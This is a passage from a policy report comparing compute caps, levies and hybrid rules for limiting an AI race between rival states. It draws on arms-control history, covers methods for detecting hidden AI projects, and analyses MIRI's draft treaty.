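Any explanation of why the Soviet Union cheated on a ban that its main rival was obeying is partly guesswork, because the official papers are still secret. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes much of the decision to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Ovchinnikov wanted money for Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind, and he seems to have got it by warning that the Americans would use genetic engineering to make weapons. Soviet officials also distrusted Nixon's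 decision. Former weapons scientists remembered being told in KGB briefings that the American programme had never stopped.

American intelligence had encouraged that belief. Even after November 1969, it used a double agent to pass on false messages that the United States was continuing its program in secret. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials, concluded that the messages did not affect the decision. If he is right, the Soviet Union cheated for other reasons. If the suspicion was genuine, though, an inspection clause might have eased it, but the negotiators had removed that clause.

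In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed 68 people, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. The United States accused Moscow of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Several American scientists doubted their government's account. Documents collected by the National Security Archive show that some pointed out the spores could have come from defensive research, which the convention allowed. So even a deadly leak did not settle whether the Soviet Union had a weapons programme.

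Proof came ten years later, when the director of one of the main laboratories defected to Britain. By then the convention had been in force for 14 years, longer than the 11 years that made cheating worthwhile in the example above.

The penalty for cheating was slight. Between May 1990 and July 1991 American and British leaders and diplomats raised the programme with Moscow as many as fifteen times, and Gorbachev denied that it existed. Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, under American pressure, and promised to close it. In September 1992 Russia agreed to let inspectors into its military laboratories, but it dragged out the talks until they ended in 1996. The three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, according to Leitenberg.

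According to the encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Arms Race*, the strategist Fred Iklé warned that detecting a violation does not settle how other states will respond, because no treaty can make punishment automatic. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute critical of arms control, argues that Washington usually avoids acting on violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. The Soviet case fits, although the United States also had a better reason not to respond in kind. It had given up biological weapons partly because it thought they had little military use, so resuming its own program would not have punished the Soviets. By contrast, a state that cheated on an AI cap would be competing for something its rival also wanted, so the rival would be far more likely to start racing again.

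### Limits on battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the nearest thing to a cap between rival powers that worked without inspectors. It limited the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers each of five powers could have. The United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, the largest warships, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012).

Coe and Vaynman explain its success by how hard it was to hide a battleship. Building one took years in a yard that spies and journalists could watch, so the other powers would have had time to respond. The same governments discussed limits on aircraft and armies but agreed on none, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers and any man of military age was a potential soldier.

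Governments did cheat by small amounts. In the 1930s Japan declared four new cruisers at 8,500 tons each when they displaced about 11,000. The hidden tonnage added up to roughly one more cruiser of the largest size allowed. Britain's naval staff knew that espionage would miss small breaches like this but did not much mind, because a large one would soon be discovered.

The powers also competed in whatever the limits did not cover. The treaty restricted the size of cruisers but not their number, so the powers built more of them until a second treaty closed the gap in 1930. A cap on compute could similarly push states to spend more on algorithms.

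Open withdrawal ended the system. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and neither Japan nor Italy signed the treaty that followed in 1936, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*. Monitoring good enough to stop Japan from cheating secretly could not make it want the limits once its leaders had decided on expansion. In the model, V had gone up and the weight on future cooperation had gone down.

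### Nuclear treaties with inspectors

The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed to freeze their nuclear missile forces in 1964, but succeeded in 1972 with the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I). Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then let each side count the other's missile silos without permission.

Satellites could not keep track of the smaller missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union carried on trucks. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 therefore needed inspectors, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it by 1991. START I, signed that year, cut their deployed long-range weapons by 30% to 40%. Wolfsthal (2020) writes in *Why Arms Control?* that such verified agreements arguably kept the nuclear race from getting worse.

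These treaties are good evidence that bitter rivals can obey limits on weapons they care about, but weaker evidence that inspections were the reason. START I came when the Cold War was ending, and critics quoted in *Arms Control and Arms Race* say that states agree to limits most easily when they least need them. A lower V would have made cheating less attractive with or without inspectors.

Later events suggest that inspections mattered. Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. Inspections under New START, the last of the big treaties, stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, though it said it would still keep to the limits. By then relations between the two countries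 had worsened so much that it is hard to tell how much of what happened was due to losing the inspectors.

### Why states refuse to be inspected

States often reject inspections even when they can make cheating unprofitable. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because an inspector who can see whether a state is cheating can also see things that would help to defeat it, which they call the transparency–security trade-off. An agreement needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would do better to use what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces. Sometimes no level of monitoring satisfies both conditions.

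Iraq is their most striking case. Saddam Hussein had suspended his chemical, biological and nuclear programmes by 1996, yet he kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. The United States took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and invaded in 2003. But the sites he protected most were his palaces and the office that ran his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams, so he had reason to fear the inspectors even with no weapons to hide.

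Iraq also shows a weakness in the deterrence condition, which assumes that a state avoids the penalty by obeying. Iraq had largely stopped its banned weapons work and was punished anyway. When others may mistake secrecy for cheating, a state gains less by obeying, so the same threat deters it less.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always agree on inspections thorough enough to make cheating unattractive, however large the temptation. Both would then save the cost of the race. In the model, a high V is therefore an obstacle to a cap only if inspectors can't check compliance without learning other things.

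The INF negotiators came close to verifying compliance without exposing each side's secrets. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, but then realised it would not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The final treaty allowed much narrower access. At a Soviet missile plant, a sensor checked whether each departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Both sides knew that some violations could go undetected and judged the risk acceptable.

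A cap on compute would be easiest to inspect if it only limited the number of chips. An inspector can count chips without learning much about what they do, as a satellite can count missile silos. A rule about which uses are allowed would require someone to look at the work itself, which may be running military software or training a company's next model. Coe and Vaynman make the related point that cyber weapons are harder to limit than warships because they are small and look much like civilian products.

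In principle, a neutral inspector that reported only whether a state was within its cap would avoid the trade-off, and Coe and Vaynman list this as one solution. But both states would have to trust the inspector to report what it found and keep everything else secret. That trust could be misplaced, since the CIA infiltrated United Nations teams in Iraq.

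## How far a hidden AI project could get before it was found

A neutral inspector can check only the chips that a state has declared. To deter covert defection, other states also have to find undeclared chips early. So far this report has treated q, the chance of finding a hidden project in time, as a free parameter. For AI, q depends heavily on the project's size, because a project with more chips can get ahead sooner but is also easier to find.

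### What outsiders can see

Chip sales leave records, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced so far can be traced to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

Large data centres are visible from above. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, uses free satellite images to date the start of land clearing and construction. It uses sharper images to count cooling units and their fans, then estimates from them how much power a site can use. One site it has studied this way is the OpenAI and Oracle data centre in Abilene, Texas, which was never a secret. Searching a whole country for an unannounced site is harder, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as one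 method among several.

Governments could also look for hidden data centres in data from the power grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at about 130 megawatts. But the work that new chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so in five years the same computing power might need only 12 megawatts. By a 2023 estimate, the world already had about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts.

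A project also needs researchers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. The same study rates spies, whistleblowers and interviews as methods that governments could have ready in less than a year. These methods can still take a long time to work, as they did with the Soviet biological weapons programme. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines inspections with supplier records, satellite images and news reports, but warns that inspectors would struggle to find a well-hidden site with strong security.

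Missing chips are also hard to notice if no one knows how many there should be. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk found that estimates of China's total vary widely, and could only hope that the American government secretly has a better estimate. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI compute.

### What inspectors could check today

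Methods for counting declared chips are much closer to ready than methods for checking what the chips do. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, it is or soon will be possible to verify how much compute a developer has, where it is, and how the developer divides it between training new systems and running existing ones. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about the computations inside a data centre, but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would add purpose-built monitoring devices to data centres. The two sides of an agreement would also jointly inspect a shared data centre and use it to process secret records without revealing them.

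Harack and colleagues deliberately chose pessimistic assumptions. They supposed, for example, that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that a treaty might have to cover secret military work. A much more optimistic proposal, *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians*, would give American and Chinese inspectors broad physical access to AI companies and let them read messages, code and records of chip use. With that access, inspectors could probably enforce detailed limits using monitoring systems the companies already have. But each government would be letting its rival's officials read its leading companies' secrets. Much of the five-year wait is the time needed to develop a way to verify compliance without exposing those secrets.

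Monitoring built into chips might eventually replace most inspectors. Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed about whether it would work between rival states. The most optimistic thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, and the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

### Estimates of what could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal a site with the power of 100,000 H100s. But they could not rule out with full confidence a site of that size, or one of 10,000 H100s, if its owner was actively hiding it. They say the exact limit on the size of a hidden site is hard to estimate from public information because it depends on what intelligence agencies can do with all their methods combined.

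*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives a somewhat more confident assessment. It says intelligence services could probably locate sites with as few as about 10,000 H100s, that it is unclear whether they could find sites with 1,000, and that the search would become quite difficult below 100. These judgements aren't probabilities, so they don't give a value for q.

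Chip smuggling gives a rough indication of how much hidden compute is discovered. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and news investigations account for the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100s. If the median is right, public evidence has revealed a little under half of the smuggled compute. If the highest figure is right, it has revealed less than a fifth.

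Governments may know more than they publish, and a treaty would add inspections and compulsory reporting. But it is much easier to learn that chips are missing than to find the building they are in. By the median estimate, smuggled chips would make up about a third of all the compute in China, and a state could use chips like these for a hidden project.

### Two clocks

Cheating pays if the hidden project gains a lasting lead before the other state can find it and stop it. Suppose the rival has the same chance, m, of finding the project each month. The project needs T months to gain a lead that the rival cannot reverse, and after finding it the rival needs R months to do something effective. The rival therefore has T − R months to find it, and

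q = 1 − (1 − m)^(T − R)

| Monthly chance of detection | 6 months to find it | 18 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 30% | 52% |
| 5% | 26% | 60% | 84% |
| 10% | 47% | 85% | 98% |

With m at 5% and a response time of six months, q is 60% if the project needs two years. If it needs only one year, q falls to 26%, even though the rival is just as good at finding it. In the earlier example with V at 4,000, the penalty needed to deter cheating would then rise from about 2,350 to about 5,350, which is more than the state would pay to be certain of being ahead.

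A slow response lets a hidden AI project get further, just as faster progress would. Moscow admitted to its biological weapons programme only about three years after a defector exposed it. A government that took three years to respond to a hidden AI project would have to find it almost at once to stop it in time.

Nobody knows how long a hidden project would need to gain a lead that its rival could not reverse, but some arithmetic suggests that compute alone would not get it there quickly. Suppose a state runs 100,000 hidden chips for a year, and its rival can switch 2 million declared chips back to training when it finds out. With 20 times the computing power, the rival could repeat the year's work in about 18 days. In practice it would need longer, because some experiments have to follow others and it might not know which better algorithms the hidden project had found. Still, a lead that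 rests only on a year of computing with a small stock of chips looks reversible.

A lasting lead would take something more, such as AI systems that rapidly improve themselves. If this happens quickly, T is short and a cap is hard to enforce, even with good satellites. If progress is gradual, fairly poor detection is acceptable, because the rival would have years to find the project.

### A draft treaty

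In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes premature superintelligence could kill everyone, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, one of the strictest proposals for a cap. The paper sets out in detail who would check what.

The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly below what it took to train models near the state of the art in August 2025. It would also ban more than 10^23 FLOP of further training of existing models. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to hand over its code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

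Each government would have 120 days to find every cluster on its territory with more than 16 H100-equivalents and move it to a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, such as running existing models. A new Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring, and inspectors from other countries would watch the chips being moved. The United States and China would also run their own checks and receive everything the technical body learned.

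The drafters worked out how quickly clusters of different sizes could complete a banned run, and planned to start with the fastest.

| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Planned date for monitoring to begin |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For every cluster except the largest, monitoring would begin at about the time the cluster could finish its first banned run. The start dates are targets for governments that cooperate, not estimates of how long it would take to find a cluster that a government was hiding.

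If a state suspected a hidden site, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The host country would have to grant access within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council had approved the inspection by consensus. The Council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

The draft doesn't give the Council the same veto over punishment. If there were credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement, any member could take what the draft calls protective actions. Sanctions and visa bans would normally come first, but members could also use cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes. The Council would review each action afterwards.

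A credible threat of air strikes on data centres would make F, the penalty for being caught, very large. But the drafters' military precedents, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, were both against countries without nuclear weapons. China and the United States have them, so each would have good reason to doubt that the other would bomb its data centres. The threat is most believable against the countries least likely to win the race.

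### Where the drafters think it could fail

The drafters admit that leaving chips in place would let a country break out of the agreement quickly. If the chips and chip factories were destroyed, the country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The drafters chose to keep the chips because existing AI systems are valuable, and they hope that monitoring and the threat of force will make up for the shorter warning time.

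A state that keeps its chips could also use them to catch up with a cheating rival's hidden project, as in the example above. But keeping the chips makes an open collapse of the agreement more dangerous, because both states could be training frontier models again within days. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, which defends a different plan for a coordinated slowdown, ranks the breakdown of a deal as a bigger risk than a covert project.

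A state that wanted to leave the MIRI agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. A state that has decided to race may well refuse, and the drafters note that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips.

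Secret research could be even harder to find than secret chips. The draft would ban research into better training algorithms and more efficient chips, and have inspectors interview researchers and place auditors in risky organisations. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of many of them. They concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers might work on a completely new approach unnoticed.

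MIRI says, in a defence of the agreement, that each year of delay makes banned research harder to prevent because algorithms and hardware keep improving. The drafters say there isn't yet the political will for such an agreement.

### How better algorithms loosen a cap

Because algorithms keep improving, a fixed limit on compute allows more capable systems every year. The MIRI agreement uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. This comes from a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023, by Anson Ho and colleagues. Their central estimate is that the compute needed halves every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months, which means it falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year.

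Suppose a system too dangerous to allow takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, a hundred times the draft's limit. On the drafters' assumptions about chip speed, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could train it in just under four months. If algorithms kept improving, fewer chips could do it in the same time.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Now | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 10,000 | 3,000 | 930 |
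| 3 times | 10,000 | 1,100 | 120 |
| 5.3 times | 10,000 | 360 | 13 |

At the middle rate, the project shrinks in two years from a size that intelligence services could probably find to one that the drafters are unsure they could find. After four years it is close to the size at which the drafters expect it to become quite difficult to find. The training run would then take about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and a few months later it would be legal under the original limit. At the fastest rate, 13 chips would be enough for the project after four years, and the draft would not require anyone to declare them.

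The regulator could tighten the cap each year to keep up. In an emergency, the Coalition Technical Body could lower the thresholds immediately, but after 30 days the change would need the agreement of both the United States and China. If the cap had to tighten by a factor of 3 each year, a limit of 16 chips would fall below one chip within three years. Inspectors would then be searching for individual chips in offices and universities, which is why the drafters think a cap on compute cannot last more than a few years without a ban on research.

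If that ban worked, algorithms would improve much more slowly than in the table, and a hidden project would have to make its own discoveries. The past rate may also be a poor guide because Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and the abilities that governments fear may not follow the same trend. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, provided about two years' worth of progress at once. If a regulator adjusts the cap on a schedule, a single discovery could make it far too loose.

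### Can a treaty count an industry?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that capping AI is a mistake in principle. Arms control works by counting weapons and limiting their number, they argue, while AI is a general industrial capability. The same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, with no difference an inspector could count. They say that chip time, trained models, engineers and electricity are all unsuited to inspections or ceilings. They also disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument.

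The example of the legal brief and the phishing campaign is a good argument against trying to verify how people use a model. It is a weaker argument against limiting the size of the models people may train, because training needs a lot of compute and happens before anyone uses the model.

Chips are also unusually easy to trace because so few companies make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares them with the dual-use equipment that nuclear suppliers agree to control. Each of those nuclear items has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

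Dodge and Hochberg accept that the supply of advanced chips is concentrated. They want the United States to use its control of that supply to deny the chips to China, which requires much the same knowledge of who has bought what as a cap would. If that knowledge is good enough to enforce export controls, it is a reasonable basis for a cap. They could answer that denial doesn't depend on Chinese honesty, and they cite men charged in Singapore with misrepresenting where AI servers were going as evidence that the present controls leak badly. But smuggled chips weaken an export ban just as they weaken a cap.

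Their strongest point is that a hidden project would be more likely to be exposed in the United States than in China. They note that American courts enforce treaties at home, and they expect the Chinese Communist Party to make sure its members ignore the rules. An American employee who knew about a hidden project could also tell a journalist or a member of Congress at less risk than a Chinese employee would face for speaking out. Washington would then have to assume a lower chance of detection, q, for a Chinese project than Beijing could assume for an American one, and would need either closer inspection of China or a heavier penalty. The MIRI draft tries to narrow the gap by offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

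Belfield says the case for controlling compute would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to train large models across scattered sites. However, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a scattered training operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret. The concentration of suppliers is also temporary. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control of the key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years, and China is spending heavily to shorten it. Once China can make large numbers of advanced chips itself, foreign sales records will be a much poorer guide to how many it has, and a cap will depend on inspectors inside Chinese factories.

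## Choosing between a levy, a cap and a mixture

Inspectors who can count chips accurately enough to enforce a cap can also collect a levy. The choice between the two therefore depends mostly on what happens if governments want to lead the race more than the regulator expected.

A carbon levy lets a power company emit more when cutting emissions proves unexpectedly expensive, which is the right outcome as long as every tonne does the same harm. A state under a levy on compute also buys more when holding back hurts it more. But if the harm is a loss of rank, the extra compute helps the state only by hurting its rival, and once the rival has done the same, neither has gained anything.

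### Why the best total does not depend on V

The ratio contest leaves out the benefits of compute other than rank, such as drug research or translation. Suppose the first unit a state buys brings it 4 in these ordinary benefits (amounts are again in hundreds of millions of dollars), and each further unit brings 0.08 less than the one before. A unit still costs 1, and it also does harm worth 1 to people in other countries. If no government cared about rank, the world would do best with 25 units in each state, because the 25th unit brings a benefit of 2, which equals its cost plus its harm.

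Suppose both governments also care about rank. Whatever one gains in rank by buying more, the other loses, so together they still do best with 25 units each, whether V is 400 or 4,000.

Without any rule, each state would buy 59 units if V is 400 and 132 if V is 4,000. At a V of 400, a levy of 5 lowers each state's purchase to 25 units. The next table shows what happens if the regulator sets either that levy or a cap of 25, and conditions then differ from what it expected.

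| What turns out differently | Best amount per state | Levy of 5 | Cap of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| The first unit brings 5 in ordinary benefits, not 4 | 38 | 30 | 25 |
| V is 4,000, not 400 | 25 | 100 | 25 |

When ordinary benefits turn out higher, the levy works as it does for carbon. Both states buy more compute, as they should, and each ends up about 4 better off than under the cap. When V turns out higher, both states quadruple their compute, but each still has an even chance of being ahead. The levy then leaves the world worse off by 225 per state, or $22.5 billion.

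Much of that loss comes from a tenfold mistake about V. If V were only 25% higher than the regulator thought, the levy would lose less than 1 per state. But the earlier estimates of V differed by a factor of forty, and a regulator who saw purchases rise could not easily tell whether compute had become more useful or the rivalry more intense.

V does affect the comparison if one state wants the lead much more than the other. In the ratio contest with a levy of 3, a state with a V of 4,000 buys 83 units and has a 91% chance of being ahead of a rival with a V of 400, which buys 8. An economist who added up the two governments' valuations would count this as a gain, since the state that values the lead more usually gets it, but the other government would be very unlikely to sign a treaty on that basis.

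The same logic applies to companies. In Gan's model of three racing companies, one of them wins the prize whatever pace they choose, so the best pace for the three together does not depend on the size of the prize. Gan measures the benefit of a month's delay by how much it reduces the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe. Acting together, the companies would accept a month's delay that reduced this sum by as little as 0.0025. When they race, each requires a reduction of at least 0.083, of which 0.075 is due to competition for the prize. Gan fitted these figures to a scenario, so they illustrate the mechanism but do not measure it.

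### What Weitzman's formula leaves out

Weitzman's 1974 formula compares the slopes of costs and benefits, and it assumes that a surprise raises or lowers the cost of restraint by the same amount at every quantity. V instead multiplies the cost, so a mistake about V changes the shadow price of a cap more when the cap is stricter. In the simple contest, where the only benefit of compute is rank, raising V from 400 to 4,000 raises the shadow price from 3 to 39 if the cap is 25 units, but only from 0 to 9 if it is 100.

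The formula can also give the wrong answer if it includes the cost of lost rank. A high V makes each state's own cost of restraint very steep, and steep costs favour a levy. But what one state loses in rank, its rival gains, so a planner acting for both should count only the costs that remain when both hold back.

Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, extended the analysis to several governments that each choose their own rule. He found that if cost surprises in different places are unrelated, each government does best by applying the original formula to its own costs and benefits. A country whose marginal costs rise faster than its marginal benefits fall will therefore choose a levy.

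*Prices vs. Quantities with Multiple Countries* (Mideksa, 2019) shows that a country's choice of a carbon tax over a cap can be bad for the group. The tax saves the country money by letting it cut emissions less when cutting is expensive, but it also makes the country's emissions unpredictable, and the country ignores the harm this does to others. With n countries whose cost surprises are unrelated, taxes are best for the group only if the marginal cost of cutting emissions is more than n times as steep as each country's marginal benefit.

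Mideksa's example has two countries whose costs are 1.2 times as steep as their benefits, so the original formula favours a tax. The best taxes give the two countries a combined welfare of 0.21, while the best quotas give 0.77. Even quotas that each country sets selfishly give 0.50, more than twice as much as the best taxes.

If the same surprise hits every country at once, taxes everywhere are best only when the marginal cost of restraint is at least 2n² times as steep as its marginal benefit, which is eight times for two countries. This case may be closer to AI, since a discovery that made compute more valuable would probably reach both leading states within months. Mideksa's countries are not rivals, so his argument for quantities is separate from the one about rank. It depends on each extra unit doing more harm as the total rises. If every unit does the same harm, the marginal benefit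 of restraint is flat and taxes are better however many countries there are.

### The two rules side by side

In the simple contest, with compute at 1 a unit, the two states together buy the following amounts.

| Total compute of both states | V = 400 | V = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 200 | 2,000 |
| Levy of 3, both pay | 50 | 500 |
| Levy of 3, one state secretly hides all its compute | 100 | 1,000 |
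| Cap of 25 each, both obey | 50 | 50 |
| Cap of 25 each, one state cheats undetected | 100 | 316 |
| Either rule, both cheat freely | 200 | 2,000 |

When V is 400, the levy and the cap lead to the same total compute, whether the states obey or cheat. When V is 4,000, total compute is lower under a cap that one state has broken than under a levy that both states pay honestly. These two totals are equal when V is 1,600, at 200 units each.

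How the total is split between the two states also matters. Under the broken cap the cheating state runs 291 units, more than the 250 either state runs under the levy. If the danger comes from the single most capable system, the broken cap is slightly worse than the levy. It is also much worse for the state that obeyed.

The cap's other weakness is that it may collapse into an open race. If the levy always holds, then at a V of 4,000 the cap still leads to less compute on average unless the chance of collapse is above about 23%. At a V of 400, any chance of collapse makes the levy better. This comparison is too favorable to the levy, because a determined rival would try to evade it too. On the other hand, if danger rises steeply with compute, even a small chance of 2,000 units might be worse than the certainty of 500.

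A levy is therefore better when V is modest or fairly well known, each unit does about the same harm, and the main uncertainty is how useful compute will be. A cap is better when V is large or unknown and the other side would probably discover a breach in time to respond. If V is large and a hidden project could win before anyone found it, neither rule will restrain the states for long.

A cap on how states use their chips also becomes harder to keep as the chips accumulate. In Gan's model, two countries pause development but keep adding compute. At the start, a follower would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader. After one year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The leader therefore has less time to react to a secret breach, so the pause requires closer monitoring. The two countries will pay for that monitoring only while it costs less than they gain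 from the pause.

In Gan's example, the agreement can last 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost prevents it from starting. Gan says that some of the national values he uses are not based on evidence. In his scenario, a follower that overtook the paused leader would still reach the final milestone after the leader, so a breach would benefit the follower only if a temporary lead were useful in itself. Limiting the number of chips as well as what states do with them still makes sense, because if the stock stopped growing, a follower would not get faster at catching up while it waited.

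### Capping the danger itself

A government could also put its ceiling on risk. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested a limit of 1% a month on the existential risk from each frontier company, as judged by outside assessors. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares a risk ceiling with rules that set how companies divide their compute. As in Weitzman's problem, the choice of rule determines what stays uncertain. A risk ceiling fixes the risk but makes the delay depend on how productive safety research turns out to be, while a compute rule fixes the dates and leaves the risk uncertain.

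Rivalry limits how much delay a single country can accept. In Gan's scenario, the regulator can add at most 12 months to the usual 18. The final system's danger is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. This takes at least 17.2 months with all compute on safety research, at the productivity Gan assumes.

If the safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive, it takes more than 30 months, and the country has to either exceed the ceiling or miss the deadline. The deadline exists only because the rival is still advancing. Under a ceiling that applied to both countries, each could wait longer for safety research to work.

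### Charging for the harm to a rival's rank

The levy of 5 that held both states to 25 units has two parts. One unit of it pays for the harm to people in other countries. The other four pay for the harm to the rival's rank. When both states have 25 units, one more unit bought by either lowers the other's chance of being ahead by one percentage point, which costs the other state 4 if V is 400. In general the charge for rank is

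V / (4x)

This equals what the buyer gains in rank from the same unit, so the two cancel and each state buys compute only for its ordinary benefits. Frank's remedy for positional spending works the same way and is the best theoretical case for a levy on AI. A levy that covers only the danger of AI is too low, because states in a race also harm each other. With a levy of 1 in the example, each would buy 50 units.

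Economists have built similar charges into models of competition among firms and among workers. The ideal tax in *Cognitive Debt* (2026) includes an arms-race term, because each person who relies more on AI raises the standard that others have to meet. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), competing firms automate more jobs than is good for them as a group. A tax equal to the harm that falls on other firms corrects this. If the government returns the revenue in lump sums, each firm earns what it would have if all had cooperated.

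Similarly, a levy need not be a burden in the contest between states. If V is 400 and each state receives the levy that its rival paid, a levy of 3 leaves each with a payoff of 175 instead of 100, the same as a cap of 25 that both obey.

But the right charge depends on V, and neither government can show the other how much it wants the lead. If V were 4,000, the charge for rank would be 40 instead of 4. The charge must also be higher when the states hold fewer units, because each unit then affects the contest more. A government that taxes its own firms can correct a wrong rate the next year, but two rival governments would have to renegotiate it, probably when one or both had become more anxious about losing.

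### Agreeing on one number

Even an imperfect levy might be easier to negotiate than a cap. Weitzman argued this for climate policy in *Global Carbon Pricing* (2017), a collection edited by Peter Cramton, David MacKay, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft. When countries negotiate quotas, each asks for a larger one. If they negotiate a single price for everyone, a country that argues for a higher price accepts higher costs at home but also gets deeper emissions cuts from the others. Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft call this kind of commitment "I will if you will".

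The contest model shows why this could matter for AI. Suppose the two states have agreed on a total of 50 units and are arguing about how to divide it. Moving one unit from one state to the other changes each state's chance of being ahead by two percentage points, worth 8 if V is 400 and 80 ($8 billion) if V is 4,000. What one gains the other loses, so they have nothing to trade. Under a common levy where each receives what the other pays, both states gain from every increase, and they can see this without knowing each other's V.

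Naval history suggests that the way a cap is divided can undermine an agreement. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to each of Britain and the United States, and resentment of that ratio helped turn Japanese naval officers against the treaty. Equal caps might avoid this, but the United States is ahead in AI and may not accept them.

A common levy does not fully settle the quarrel about rank, because the two sides could still disagree about whether to charge per unit or by percentage. They would also have to watch each other's budgets for hidden refunds. A price that both sides readily accept may be too low to restrain them if V is large.

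### A cap with a fee above it

A mixture can combine some of the advantages of a levy and a cap. In *Effluent Charges and Licenses under Uncertainty* (1976), Marc Roberts and Michael Spence proposed giving polluters a fixed number of permits and charging a penalty for each unit of pollution beyond them. If cutting pollution is cheap, the number of permits sets the total. If it is very expensive, polluters can pay the penalty instead, which limits the cost.

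Suppose each state may run 25 units without a fee and pays a fee of 10 on every unit above that. At a V of 400 both states stay at 25, because the next unit is worth only 3 more than it costs before the fee. They stay at 25 until V reaches 1,100. At a V of 4,000 each state runs 91 units.

In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, the blogger thezvi suggests something between a levy and a cap: a tax on training runs that rises faster than their size. Small models would stay cheap and the largest would become very expensive. A version for states could charge 0.12 times the number of units a state already has, which comes to 3 at 25 units and 12 at 100.

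| Total compute of both states | V = 400 | V = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat levy of 3 | 50 | 500 |
| 25 free units each, then a fee of 10 | 50 | 182 |
| Charge that climbs by 0.12 a unit | 50 | 174 |
| Cap of 25 each, both obey | 50 | 50 |

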